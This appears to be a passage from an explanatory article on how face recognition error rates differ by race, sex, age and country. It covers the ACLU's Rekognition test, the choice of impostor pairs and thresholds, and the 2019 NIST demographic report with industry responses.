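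The percentage is a similarity score on Amazon's own scale, so 80% does not mean that four in five matches are correct. The test involved about 13.4 million comparisons (535 × 25,000). If each of the 28 members matched one mugshot and the software compared every pair separately, the FMR was about two in a million. That is lower than many verification systems need, but one search in 19 still produced a false match because each face was compared with 25,000 strangers. A stricter threshold would have removed false matches, as Amazon said. But a count of zero false matches at 99% can't show whether the groups differ, and it is of limited use without the number of correct matches lost at that threshold. The ACLU was right that the default matters too, because users who never change it get its error rates.

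The other objection, which Gizmodo quotes from Wood's post, is harder to answer: a gallery of mugshots might itself be skewed. If Rekognition only ever confused white people with white people and people of colour with people of colour, with the same FMR for both kinds of pair, a member's risk would depend on how many mugshots came from the member's own group. A gallery with 18,000 people of colour and 7,000 white people would then produce a ratio of 2.6, about what the ACLU found, without any difference in FMR between the groups. Wood complained that the ACLU had not released its data, and without knowing the make-up of the gallery, nobody can tell how much of the gap it explains.

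Gizmodo's writer replied that police galleries are skewed in the same way, because American police arrest darker-skinned people more often, and that Wood's argument was therefore a reason for police not to use the technology at all. This is correct about who bears the risk of a police search, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm treats two groups differently.

### Classification errors as evidence about recognition

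Press coverage of *Gender Shades* mostly ignored the difference between guessing someone's gender and recognising them. The New York Times headlined its story "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". Buolamwini and Gebru had listed verification and identification as future work, and the project's web page explained the distinction, but their paper opened with the danger of a wrongful accusation based on face recognition.

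Amazon relied heavily on this distinction in its response to the follow-up audit. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood wrote that facial analysis and facial recognition used different technology and training data, so tests of one could not measure the accuracy of the other. He also said that Raji and Buolamwini had used an outdated version. According to Wood, Amazon had tested the latest version on more than 12,000 images, from 1,000 men and 1,000 women in each of six ethnic groups, and had found no significant difference in gender classification between the groups. For recognition, it had compared parliamentary portraits with a million other images and found no false matches at the 99% threshold. Wood did not give a miss rate or results by group for that test. He added that outsiders could not download Rekognition to test it, and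 that NIST would have to test it as an online service. Outside audits were therefore one of the few independent checks on the product.

Grother and colleagues at NIST, who had less at stake commercially, also objected in their 2019 report to using gender classification studies as evidence about recognition. But they called the MIT work a "cautionary tale in two respects", since it showed that demographic group could have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces, and that performance varied widely between developers. They listed it with the Georgetown report among the reasons for their own study, which measured group differences in recognition directly.

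These audits did not settle whether errors in gender classification and face recognition go together. A photograph that misleads a gender classifier might also cause recognition errors, for example because it is underexposed. Qiu and colleagues, at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology, tested this on 127,319 MORPH mugshots of 26,401 people, whom they divided into African-American and Caucasian men and women. They ran three gender classifiers (Amazon's, Microsoft's and one they trained themselves) and two recognition algorithms, the open-source ArcFace and a commercial product they could not name. The parliamentary portraits were unsuitable because a recognition test needs several photographs of the same person.

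Qiu and colleagues compared the scores of non-mated pairs according to whether the gender classifier had labeled both images correctly, only one or neither. With Microsoft's classifier and ArcFace, pairs with one misclassified image had the lowest average scores in all four groups. This makes sense, since the classifier had labeled one face male and the other female. Pairs with two errors scored highest but were rare. Among African-American women, pairs with one error outnumbered them by about 52 to 1. Qiu and colleagues concluded that a misclassified image was slightly less likely than others to be part of a false match.

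The effect was reversed for mated pairs. For every combination of classifier, recognition algorithm and group, people with at least one misclassified photograph had lower average similarity scores between their own photographs, so they were more likely to suffer a false non-match. A change of hairstyle, for instance, could make one photograph look unlike the rest and also mislead the classifier.

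The differences were small, and there were exceptions for non-mated pairs with some of the other combinations. Qiu and colleagues also inferred the effect on errors from the score distributions instead of counting errors at a fixed threshold. Their finding on false non-matches is firmer than their finding on false matches, because false matches come only from the highest scores.

All three classifiers made the most errors on African-American women. When Krishnapriya and colleagues ran recognition algorithms on MORPH images at a single threshold, African Americans had more false matches and fewer false non-matches than Caucasians. This is the opposite of what one would expect if classification errors were a reliable guide to recognition errors.

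## Which pairs are compared and at what threshold

African Americans had more false matches but fewer false non-matches than Caucasians in the MORPH result, which comes from comparing people of the same race at one threshold for everyone. The same photographs and algorithms could have given a different gap, or even one in the opposite direction, with randomly chosen pairs or a separate threshold for each group. Studies published between 2012 and 2019 showed how much these two choices matter.

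### Random strangers are easy to tell apart

A collection with two photographs each of 1,000 people gives 1,000 mated pairs and about two million non-mated pairs. Testers commonly used all the non-mated pairs, or a random sample of them. But two people picked at random usually differ in sex, age or race, and that difference is often enough for an algorithm to reject the pair. If a collection has equal numbers of men and women, four equally common races and five equally common age bands, only one non-mated pair in 40 is a matched impostor pair, meaning that the two people share the same sex, race and age band.

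In a 2012 study, Phillips and colleagues measured how the choice of non-mated pairs affects accuracy estimates. They fused three of the best algorithms from the 2006 vendor test and tested the result on University of Notre Dame photographs with uncontrolled lighting. They used two sets of image pairs, one moderately difficult and one difficult. Both sets showed the same people, and each had 3,306 mated and 1,180,438 non-mated pairs. They restricted the non-mated pairs to people of the same sex, the same race or both, which they called "yoking". Each time, they set the threshold to give an FMR of 0.1% on the remaining pairs.

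| Non-mated pairs used | FNMR, moderately difficult | FNMR, difficult |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21% | 85% |
| Same sex | 26% | 88% |
| Same race | 26% | 89% |
| Same sex and race | 31% | 92% |

The mated pairs were the same in every row, so only the threshold can explain the change. Two different people get higher scores when they are of the same sex and race, so the threshold has to rise to keep the FMR at 0.1%. The researchers found the same pattern in a second collection, from Sandia National Laboratories, whose volunteers had a much wider range of ages.

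The effect is far larger if the threshold stays fixed and the FMR can change. Howard, Sirotin and Vemury (2019), in *The Effect of Broad and Specific Demographic Homogeneity on the Imposter Distributions*, ran one leading commercial algorithm at a fixed threshold. Its FMR was more than 400 times higher for pairs of people of the same age, sex and race than for pairs who differed. Sex and race accounted for most of the increase. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of work at the Florida Institute of Technology and Notre Dame, lists the data as about 6,000 images of 363 people and another 199. With so few people, the exact ratio is uncertain, especially since pairs that share a person are not independent, but even a ratio several times smaller would matter.

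Random pairing can also create or hide a gap between groups. Suppose 90% of the people in a test belong to group A and 10% to group B. Same-group pairs match falsely 400 times in a million, and cross-group pairs once in a million. If each person is compared with random impostors, the FMR is about 360 in a million for group A (0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 1) and 41 in a million for group B (0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 1). Group A's FMR is about nine times as high, although the algorithm performs identically on the two groups. Now suppose the algorithm is ten times worse at telling members of group B apart, with 4,000 false matches per million same-group pairs. Group B's measured FMR rises to about 401 in a million, only 11% above group A's despite the tenfold difference. Amazon's objection to the ACLU test, that the mugshot gallery might be skewed, relied on the same arithmetic. In MORPH, 79% of the people are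 African American, so random pairing would have distorted the comparison similarly.

Howard and colleagues therefore separated two questions. "Broad homogeneity" is the tendency of any two people from the same group to score higher than two people from different groups. "Specific homogeneity" concerns how matched pairs from one group compare with matched pairs from another. Their results on specific homogeneity differed from the usual pattern, with older White men having the highest FMR and older Black men the lowest. Among men under 40, according to the 2023 review, the FMR was higher for African Americans. So the direction of a racial gap can depend on age, which is a reason to match pairs on age as well as on sex and race. The study used one algorithm and a few hundred people, though, so the reversal may not be general.

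In tests so far, face algorithms have given two different people a higher similarity score when they share the same sex and race. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial face algorithms and one iris recognition algorithm on data from 333 volunteers, who had used 11 face camera systems at a 2018 test event. For each volunteer, the researchers found the score that only 1% of comparisons with other people exceeded, separately for the four combinations of same or different sex and same or different race. With all five face algorithms, this score was higher for pairs of the same sex and race than for pairs that differed in both. The iris algorithm showed no such effect.

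This could mean that faces within a group are simply more alike, and that no face algorithm could avoid the effect. To examine this, Howard and colleagues arranged each algorithm's average scores in a table of every volunteer against every other. They used principal components analysis, a statistical method that breaks such a table into separate patterns of variation, and looked for patterns that sorted the volunteers by sex and race. These patterns explained 10% of the variation in scores on average, ranging from 6% to 14% across algorithms. When the researchers rebuilt the scores without them, the scores of same-group and cross-group pairs became more alike, but mated and non-mated scores were less well separated. *Quantifying Race and Gender Effects in Face versus Iris Algorithms* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020), a conference talk on the same work, reports that the best algorithm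 still separated the scores better after this change than any of the other four had before it. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from what information developers let their algorithms use. But the team only edited a table of scores for 333 people, and did not build an algorithm that could verify new people.

Even with better algorithms, the FMR at a fixed threshold can differ greatly between matched and random pairs, as it did for Howard's commercial algorithm. Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, repeated the yoking experiment with a fusion of 2006 algorithms and three deep networks. They used Notre Dame photographs taken indoors, in three sets of increasing difficulty with 380 to 389 people each. Yoking reduced the accuracy of all four algorithms, but much less for the two newest. But they measured accuracy as the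 share of mated pairs accepted, and the newest algorithms gave nearly all mated pairs scores well above the threshold, so a modest rise in the threshold rejects few of them.

The right impostors for a test also depend on who would try to get in. Someone who finds a phone in a taxi is much like a random stranger, though probably from the same city. Someone who wants to travel on another person's passport will choose one with a similar photograph, so even matched impostor pairs are easier to tell apart than the faces in a real attempt. Phillips and colleagues modelled this case in 2012 by choosing impostors who resembled the target, and this choice also affected measured accuracy. Matched pairs have become the usual choice for comparing groups. In *Fairness in Biometrics*, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020) count only same-group pairs because cross-group pairs produce far fewer false matches,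 and they see no point in requiring the two rates to be equal. However, tests that use only matched pairs can't measure the added risk to a group that makes up most of a police gallery or watch list.

### Separate error curves hide a gap

After choosing the pairs, testers have to decide at what threshold to compare the groups. Many studies, including the 2012 mugshot study, plotted a separate error curve for each group or measured each group's accuracy at its own threshold. An error curve shows the FNMR at each FMR as the threshold changes. (Researchers often plot the share of mated pairs accepted instead, and call the result an ROC curve.) Comparing two groups at the same FMR holds one error equal and compares the other, but if the groups' non-mated scores differ, they reach that FMR at different thresholds, which the curves don't show.

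An invented example shows what this can hide. All scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Non-mated scores average 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and mated scores average 6 in group A and 6.5 in group B. Both kinds of score are therefore half a unit higher in group B. At a threshold T, the error rates are:

FMR_A = 1 − Φ(T) and FMR_B = 1 − Φ(T − 0.5)

FNMR_A = Φ(T − 6) and FNMR_B = Φ(T − 6.5)

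Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x.

| Shared threshold | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | FNMR, group A | FNMR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1 in 100 | 3.4 in 100 | 0.012% | 0.0015% |
| 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 | 6.4 in 10,000 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 4.75 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10.5 in 1,000,000 | 10.6% | 4.0% |

Group B's error rates at any threshold are the same as group A's at a threshold half a unit lower, so the two groups have identical curves of false non-match rate against false match rate. A tester who compared only these curves would report no gap. But at a single threshold of 3.72 for both groups, group B's false match rate would be more than six times group A's, and group A's false non-match rate would be four times group B's.

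The ratio between the two FMRs also depends on the threshold. For the same algorithm and people, it is 3.4 at the loosest setting in the table and about 10 at the strictest. A report that one group has "ten times the false matches" is therefore incomplete without the threshold. Real scores follow a normal distribution only approximately, so testers have to measure the ratio at the setting they care about rather than extrapolate from a looser one.

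The 2012 study by Phillips and colleagues provides a real example, although they designed the experiment for another purpose. They tested mated pairs of one race against non-mated pairs of the same race or the other race, always at an FMR of 0.1%. The non-mated pairs alone determine the threshold, so two tests with the same non-mated pairs share a threshold even if their mated pairs differ. The table gives the FNMR for the moderately difficult pairs.

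| Pairs used to set the threshold | FNMR, Caucasian | FNMR, Asian |
|---|---|---|
| Non-mated Caucasian pairs | 34% | 15% |
| Non-mated Asian pairs | 51% | 30% |

If each race has its own threshold, the FNMR is 34% for Caucasians and 30% for Asians, a difference of 4 points. At either shared threshold, the difference is about 20 points. For the difficult pairs, the threshold also changes which group has the lower FNMR. With separate thresholds, the FNMR is lower for Caucasians (92% against 94%), but at the threshold from the Caucasian pairs, it is lower for Asians (84% against 92%). Asians also have a higher FMR at any shared threshold, because their non-mated pairs score higher. Error rates this high come from old algorithms and bad photographs, but the same arithmetic applies to new ones.

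### What "less accurate" can mean

In *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019) tested two commercial algorithms and two public deep networks on mugshots from a cleaned version of MORPH. The dataset had 42,620 images of 10,350 African Americans and 10,611 images of 2,769 Caucasians. They drew a separate error curve for each race. The curves were better for Caucasians with the older commercial algorithm and the older network (VGG), and better for African Americans with the newer commercial algorithm and the newer network (ResNet).

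At a shared threshold, all four algorithms showed the same pattern, because both mated and non-mated scores were higher for African Americans. The algorithms differed only in the size of these two shifts, which determined which group had the better curve. Someone who read only those curves would conclude that two algorithms were biased against African Americans and two against Caucasians. Grother had described similar score differences in a 2017 talk, using other algorithms and photographs, so the pattern was not limited to MORPH.

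ResNet's results were close to the invented example. Krishnapriya and colleagues summarised its scores with d-prime, the distance between the average mated score and the average non-mated score, measured in standard deviations. It was 6.69 for African Americans and 6.59 for Caucasians, against 6 for both groups in the example. ResNet separated mated and non-mated scores about equally well for both races, but at different places on the scale. This is reasonable evidence that neither race was harder for ResNet in general. It is weak evidence about errors at a strict threshold, because d-prime assumes normal distributions, which these were not, and describes averages rather than the highest non-mated scores.

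The claim that an algorithm is "less accurate for group B" has no single meaning. Even a comparison of total errors depends on how often impostors try. In the invented example at a threshold of 3.72, group B has fewer errors in total unless there are more than about 16 impostor attempts for every genuine one. Impostor attempts are much rarer than that at a border gate, so group B would have fewer errors there. In a search of a large database, nearly every comparison is between different people, so group B would have more. An error count also treats rejecting a genuine traveller and letting an impostor through as equally serious, which few system owners would accept.

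Separate thresholds may also have enlarged the gap between Black and White faces in the 2012 mugshot study. If Black people's non-mated scores were higher, as in MORPH, the Black group's threshold was higher too, which alone would have raised its FNMR.

Some studies reduce each curve to the area under it, which is the chance that a random mated pair scores higher than a random non-mated pair. A perfect algorithm has an area of 1. For the newest algorithm that Cavazos and colleagues tested, the area was 0.99967 for Caucasian faces and 0.99989 for East Asian faces, which suggests a tiny advantage for East Asians. But at FMRs below 0.1%, the same algorithm accepted a larger share of Caucasian mated pairs than of East Asian ones. The two results can differ because the area averages over all thresholds, most of which nobody would use. The difference at low FMRs rests on few pairs, as the researchers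 acknowledged, and it was clearest on the hardest photographs and nearly absent on the easiest.

All four algorithms also needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces than for Caucasian faces to reach the same FMR. At a shared threshold, East Asians would therefore have more false matches, regardless of the area under the curve. NIST's demographic report, also from 2019, adopted both rules, comparing groups on matched pairs at a fixed threshold.

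### A threshold for each group

One remedy for unequal errors at a single threshold is to set a separate threshold for each group. In the invented example, a threshold of 4.22 for group B and 3.72 for group A would give both groups an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and an FNMR of 1.1%. Cavazos and colleagues considered a uniform threshold inadequate and inequitable when groups have different score distributions, and recommended choosing a separate threshold for each race.

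Separate thresholds equalise both error rates only when a group's mated and non-mated scores shift by the same amount. Suppose group B's mated scores averaged 6 instead of 6.5. A threshold of 4.22 would still equalise the FMRs, but group B's FNMR would be 3.8% against 1.1% for group A. Separate error curves show whether separate thresholds could close the gap in both errors or only in one. Even in the favourable case, the higher threshold would reduce false matches in group B but roughly quadruple its FNMR, from 0.3% to 1.1%, and not all of the group's members would call that an improvement.

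De Freitas Pereira and Marcel object to separate thresholds on two grounds. First, they think it may be unethical to require a closer match from some people than from others because of their race or sex. Second, the system would have to classify each person into a group, and it can make mistakes in doing so, with more mistakes for some groups than for others. Audits of gender classifiers, which did worst on darker-skinned women, give some support to this worry.

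Records could sometimes replace the classifier. A border gate could read sex, date of birth and nationality from a passport, but passports usually don't give race. Cavazos and colleagues point out that race is not biologically a set of separate categories, and that people of mixed race don't fit a single one. Somebody would have to decide which threshold applied to them. If the system judged the group from the live image, an impostor might try to look like a member of the group with the lowest threshold.

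A related method adjusts the scores so that different groups' distributions line up, then applies one threshold to the adjusted scores. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* that such methods need extra comparisons with a reference set of faces, and often need to know or guess each person's group. The adjustment in effect gives each group its own threshold, so the ethical objection to group-specific thresholds also applies.

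An owner can avoid using labels by choosing one threshold strict enough for the group with the highest FMR. In the example, a threshold of 4.22 for everyone keeps group B's FMR at 1 in 10,000 and lowers group A's to about 1 in 82,000, but raises group A's FNMR from 1.1% to 3.8%. Everyone gets at least the protection the owner promised, though the ratio between the two FMRs grows from 6 to 8. An owner who wants to limit the risk for every group should prefer this to a looser threshold, but someone who judges fairness by the ratio alone would consider it worse. Choosing the threshold also requires a prior test that includes the group with the highest FMR.

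Few system owners set a separate threshold for each group, but researchers routinely do so when they score algorithms. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel warned in 2020 that comparing groups by the area under their curves can give a false impression of fairness, because it assumes a separate threshold for each group. Six years later, Linghu and colleagues found that most papers still scored algorithms in a similar way. Racial Faces in the Wild, a common benchmark, has separate sets of Caucasian, African, Asian and Indian faces. Researchers choose the threshold that maximises accuracy on each set, then compare the accuracies.

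In the invented example, with equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs, the best thresholds are 3.0 for group A and 3.5 for group B. At these thresholds, both groups have an accuracy of 99.87%, so the gap disappears. A shared threshold is also not enough if the two errors are still combined into one accuracy figure. At a shared threshold of 3.25, both groups have an accuracy of 99.82%, although group B's FMR is five times group A's, because group A's extra false non-matches exactly cancel group B's extra false matches.

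Linghu and colleagues call the per-group results "overly optimistic" and strongly discourage using them in future work. For their main results, they follow the ISO/IEC standard, using one threshold for all groups and reporting FMR and FNMR separately. They compare only people from the same ethnic group, and for one of their three test sets, the benchmark's creators had picked the most difficult such pairs. They still report the older accuracy figures so that readers can compare their method with earlier ones.

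## The NIST demographic report of 2019

NIST had been charting group differences for two years when it published its demographic report in December 2019. In 2017 it began to issue a report on verification algorithms about once a month, adding new algorithms as developers submitted them. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2017) charted how sex and race affected errors on mugshots, how sex affected errors on visa photographs, and how country of birth and age affected the false non-match rate (FNMR). Of the 126 charts in the August edition, 105 showed false match rates across regions, countries and ages, three for each of 35 algorithms.

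The report also noted high false match rates for people from certain countries. Often the cause was an upward shift in all the non-mated scores, sometimes by two standard deviations, rather than a few unusually high scores. In the earlier invented example, a shift of that size would multiply an FMR of 1 in 10,000 by more than 400. Where all the scores shifted, a few mislabelled photographs or pairs of twins are unlikely to have caused the high rates.

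NIST gave these results to the developers, hoping that they would reduce the gaps. In their 2019 report, Grother and colleagues wrote that some developers might have reduced them, but that a developer's main incentive in a NIST test was to lower the overall FNMR. The 2019 report used much larger sets of photographs than the monthly reports and also covered database searches.

### Photographs, labels and algorithms

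NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, mostly companies, on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The algorithms were prototypes that the developers did not necessarily sell in that form. NIST ran them as submitted, without further training. The photographs came from four collections that the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI used in their work. All four had labels for sex and age.

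| Collection | Quality | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshots taken in the United States | Good | Race |
| Applications for immigration benefits | Good | Country of birth |
| Visa applications | Good | Country of birth |
| Travellers entering the United States | Lower, because officers took them quickly | Country of birth |

Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other collections, NIST used country of birth as a proxy for race and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. It grouped these into seven regions: Eastern Europe, Central America, West Africa, the Caribbean, East Africa, South Asia (including Iran and Iraq) and East Asia. Country of birth is also useful for border control, because passports show it.

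### False match rates by country, sex and age

In the main test of false matches, Grother and colleagues ran 126 verification algorithms on 195 billion non-mated pairs, made by pairing each of 442,019 application photographs with each of 441,517 photographs of other people. They had set each algorithm's threshold on 93 million non-mated pairs of mugshots, aiming for an FMR of 3 in 100,000, and they used that threshold for every demographic group.

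The table gives results for two of the algorithms. Imperial College London submitted one, which was among the more accurate, and the Chinese company Yitu submitted the other. Each figure is the number of false matches per 100,000 pairs of people who were both aged 35 to 50, of the same sex and born in the same country.

| Country of birth | Imperial, men | Imperial, women | Yitu, men |
|---|---|---|---|
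| Poland | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Mexico | 71 | 110 | 37 |
| Nigeria | 47 | 120 | 11 |
| China | 100 | 280 | 3 |
| Vietnam | 150 | 540 | 11 |
| Somalia | 680 | 4,900 | 250 |

With the Imperial algorithm, the FMR for Polish men was about what the threshold was meant to give. The rate was about 14 times higher for Nigerian men, 44 times higher for Vietnamese men and 200 times higher for Somali men. Most other algorithms had similar gaps, and false match rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. The rates were usually highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, somewhat lower for those born in South Asia and Central America, and lowest for those born in Eastern Europe. The order varied between algorithms, as the table shows for Mexican and Nigerian men.

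The FMR for East African faces was often about 100 times the target. Grother and colleagues compared this to protecting an account with a two-digit PIN instead of a four-digit one.

Women's false match rates (FMRs) were generally 2 to 5 times men's. This gap was smaller than the gaps between regions, but the two can multiply. With one cluster of algorithms, the FMR was at the target of about 0.003% for white men, about 0.012% for Eastern European women, and about 0.3% for West African women. The hundredfold gap between white men and West African women was therefore a fourfold difference for sex multiplied by a 25-fold difference for region.

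Country labels also revealed differences that a single label such as "Black" or "African" would have hidden. With the Imperial algorithm, photos of a Nigerian man and a Somali man falsely matched only about 3 to 5 times in 100,000 comparisons, about as often as photos of two different Polish men. False matches were common within West Africa, within East Africa, and between West Africa and the Caribbean, but not between West Africans and Ethiopians or Somalis. If NIST had put everyone born in Africa into one group, the cross-country pairs would have lowered the group's FMR and hidden the high rate for Somalis.

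False match rates were also higher for children and older people. NIST measured this on visa photographs because the application photographs included nobody under 12. It set the Imperial algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm falsely matched 1 in 10,000 random pairs of people. Among people of the same sex and region, the algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 1,600 pairs of people in their early twenties, 1 in 100 pairs of people over 72, and 1 in 40 pairs of children aged four or under.

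On the mugshots, NIST compared 3 million pairs for each combination of sex and race, at a threshold that gave white men a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. American Indians had the highest rates with most algorithms. With the Imperial algorithm, the rate was 68 times higher for American Indian women than for white men, 47 times higher for American Indian men, about 10 times higher for Black women and 2.5 times higher for Black men. NIST did not know why the rates were so high for American Indians. It doubted that the cause was the FBI filing the same people under two identities, because fingerprints back up the identities in that collection.

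A few algorithms, from SenseTime, Panasonic and a Shenzhen research institute, had high false match rates for almost every group on the application photographs. The likely reason is that the threshold set on mugshots did not suit application photographs, although both sets were well-lit portraits. A buyer who copied a threshold from a test on different images could also get too many false matches for all users.

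### Algorithms developed in China

The Yitu column in the table shows no gap between Chinese and Polish men. Several other algorithms from China, including those from Hikvision, Dahua and Megvii (the company behind Face++), also had much lower false match rates on East Asian faces than most algorithms from elsewhere. In some cases these rates were lower than those for white faces, reversing the usual gap.

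This result suggests that a high FMR for East Asian faces is avoidable. It also fits the "other-race effect" that Phillips and colleagues had found in 2011. Grother and colleagues thought training data was a possible cause. Yitu had said at a 2017 meeting in London that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals, but NIST did not know whether the company had also used other photographs.

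The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Some of the most accurate Chinese algorithms, including those from SenseTime and DeepGlint, had the usual high FMRs for East Asians. The few algorithms that NIST believed came from India and Bangladesh were no better on South Asian faces. Yitu's algorithm also had a fairly low FMR for Nigerian men, which a training set full of Chinese faces does not obviously explain. Training data may still be the main cause, but NIST knew where the developers were based and had not seen their training data.

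NIST was less careful on this point in its announcement. It first limited the exception to "some" algorithms developed in Asian countries, but then said that algorithms developed in Asia had no such dramatic difference between Asian and Caucasian faces. The detailed results do not support this broader claim.

### False non-match rates

The gaps in FNMR were much smaller than those in FMR, usually less than a factor of 3, and did not favour the same groups. They also differed more from one algorithm to another. The next table gives both error rates for the Imperial algorithm on mugshots, with the same strict threshold for all groups. False matches are per 100,000 pairs of different people of the same sex and race.

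| Group | False matches | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian women | 50 | 1.70% |
| Asian women | 4 | 1.43% |
| Black women | 2.5 | 0.36% |
| White women | 1 or fewer | 0.77% |
| American Indian men | 25 | 1.21% |
| Asian men | 1.6 | 0.51% |
| Black men | 1 or fewer | 0.21% |
| White men | 1 or fewer | 0.62% |

American Indian women had the highest rates of both false matches and false non-matches. Black men and women had the lowest false non-match rates for their sex. The rate for Black men was about a third of the rate for white men, and the rate for Black women was about half the rate for white women. Black women nevertheless had more false matches than white women. Krishnapriya and colleagues had found the same combination in the MORPH mugshots.

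Black people also had the lowest FNMR across the 52 most accurate algorithms taken together. Grother and colleagues warned that this might have nothing to do with race. Faces change with age, so a group would have fewer false non-matches if less time passed between each person's two photographs, and the researchers had not yet checked those intervals.

The result was different for comparisons between application photographs and the hurried pictures taken at the border, where people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest FNMR. For the more accurate algorithms, the rates differed between countries by a factor of two or three, with El Salvador near the bottom and Somalia at the top. Inspection of the border photographs showed that bright light behind the traveller had often left dark skin underexposed.

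The false non-match rate (FNMR) depended far more on the algorithm than on the traveller's birthplace. On the border photographs, FNMRs ranged from about 0.1% to above 10% depending on the algorithm. The most accurate algorithm, from VisionLabs, had an FNMR below 1% for every group except Liberian and Somali women under 45, for whom it was below 1.4%. When both photographs were good application portraits, errors were so rare that the team had difficulty measuring any differences between groups.

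Women usually had a higher FNMR than men, as in the tests of the early 2000s, but there were many exceptions. In the border comparisons, men born in Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica had higher rates than women born there. Grother and colleagues therefore concluded that the data did not support any universal statement about how false non-matches vary with sex or age.

### What NIST did not study

The team did not try to explain the gaps. They did not relate errors to skin tone, partly because estimating skin tone from photographs would require another algorithm, which might work better for some groups than others. They also did not fit the kind of regression model that the Colorado State researchers had used, which would have required a separate model for each algorithm and a great deal of computation. They suggested such models as a sensible next step.

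The 2019 NIST report used no images from the internet or from surveillance video, so its results may not apply to searches with poor photographs. It also had no data on how people used the cameras, how long each attempt took or how often a camera failed to take a usable picture.

The report gives no average gap across all the algorithms. Grother and colleagues wrote that averages over different distributions seldom mean much, and compared this to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. A system also usually runs only one algorithm, so its owner needs the results for that algorithm. The results for individual algorithms are in 17 annexes, which contain more than 1,200 pages of charts, usually with one chart per algorithm.

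This gives a buyer good reason to ignore an industry average, but it is less helpful to a legislator who wants to know how common large gaps are. NIST partly answered that question by charting the middle and spread of the FNMRs for the 52 most accurate algorithms and by stating that most of the algorithms it tested had gaps. In 2022, it published a report on measures that summarise one algorithm's gaps in a single number.

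The team also did not test any remedies, though they discussed several. Developers could train algorithms on more diverse faces or change the training objective. A system could require a match on both the face and the iris, because iris algorithms do not confuse people of the same sex and race more often than they confuse other people. Higher-resolution cameras could capture skin texture, which can distinguish identical twins, who caused false matches at every practical threshold in NIST's tests.

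Grother and colleagues rejected separate thresholds for each group, mainly on security grounds. If a border system chose the threshold based on the group recorded in a traveller's passport, passports from countries with low thresholds would become more valuable to impostors, and a black market for them could develop. They accepted that a system's owner might reasonably tolerate a high FMR for a group that rarely uses the system, such as elderly people at a nightclub. They also noted that nobody had formally specified how large a gap between groups is acceptable for any biometric application.

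### How industry and its critics read the results

In response to the report, Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, said that government scientists had now confirmed that the technology was flawed and biased. He warned that a single false match could lead to a missed flight, a long interrogation or a false arrest. The results support his first claim for most of the algorithms NIST tested, if "biased" means that error rates differed between groups. The harms he listed come mainly from database searches, where the results were more varied than in verification.

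A think tank and a trade association emphasised how few errors the best algorithms made. The think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, published *The Critics Were Wrong* in January 2020. The Security Industry Association, whose members sell security products, published a paper by Parker, its head of government relations, the same year. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, Parker argued that the technology worked far better across racial groups than the press had reported.

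His best-known point was that the most accurate technologies had "undetectable" differences between groups, which he thought cast doubt on claims of inherent bias. Grother and colleagues used that word only for the false positives of some identification algorithms, developed by Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks. It did not describe these algorithms' missed matches or any verification algorithm. The team had tested identification only on mugshots, mostly of Black and white adults aged 20 to 40.

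Identification algorithms have a gallery of other faces, which a developer can use to make scores more uniform across groups. A phone that compares one face with one stored image has no such gallery. The six developers' results show that a gap in false positives is not inevitable in a search, and Parker was right about inherent bias to that extent. Later in his paper, he correctly described the finding as one about false positives in identification.

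He also noted that the six included current suppliers to the FBI and to US Customs and Border Protection. But NIST had tested prototypes, and a company's contract does not show which version an agency runs or what threshold it uses.

Parker quoted NIST as finding that demographic differentials were "much smaller", with error rates generally below 1%. In the original passage, Grother and colleagues compared false non-match rates with the much higher error rates of the gender classifiers in *Gender Shades*. The comparison does not apply to false matches, where NIST found the large gaps.

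Parker argued that the ratios between false match rates looked alarming only because the rates were tiny. Outside Somalia, nearly all of the comparisons between countries had an FMR below 1%, and only four of 116 algorithms had an FMR above 1% for any group in the mugshots. This is a fair warning against reading a ratio alone, but 1% is far above the rates NIST was aiming for. It had set the thresholds to give an FMR of 0.003% on one set of photographs and 0.01% on the other, so a group's FMR could be hundreds of times the first target, or nearly 100 times the second, and still be below 1%. An FMR of 1% would also mean that the system accepted one impostor in a hundred, which few owners of a secure system would tolerate.

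Parker's criticism of the Somali results was stronger. One of the more accurate algorithms had an FMR of about 1% for Somalis but only 0.07% for Ethiopians, whose largest ethnic groups he considered closely related to Somalis. He suspected that labelling errors or differences in how the photographs were taken had contributed. NIST had already considered labelling errors and small samples. The figure for Somali men came from 1.7 million comparisons among 1,974 men. FMRs were also high when NIST compared Somalis with Ethiopians, where the same person is unlikely to appear under two names, and the average scores for Somali pairs were high too. Most Somali women wore a headdress that left only the face visible, but the men almost never did. These checks make labelling errors unlikely, but they do not rule out differences in the photographs.

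Parker also repeated NIST's point that gaps in false positives do not matter when police search with the threshold set to zero, but he left out the evidence NIST had cited that human reviewers vary in ability and can be poor at comparing faces. He thought human review might explain why US police had used the technology for more than a decade without a known mistaken arrest. The Federation of American Scientists has since documented at least nine mistaken arrests.

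### A checklist for reporting group differences

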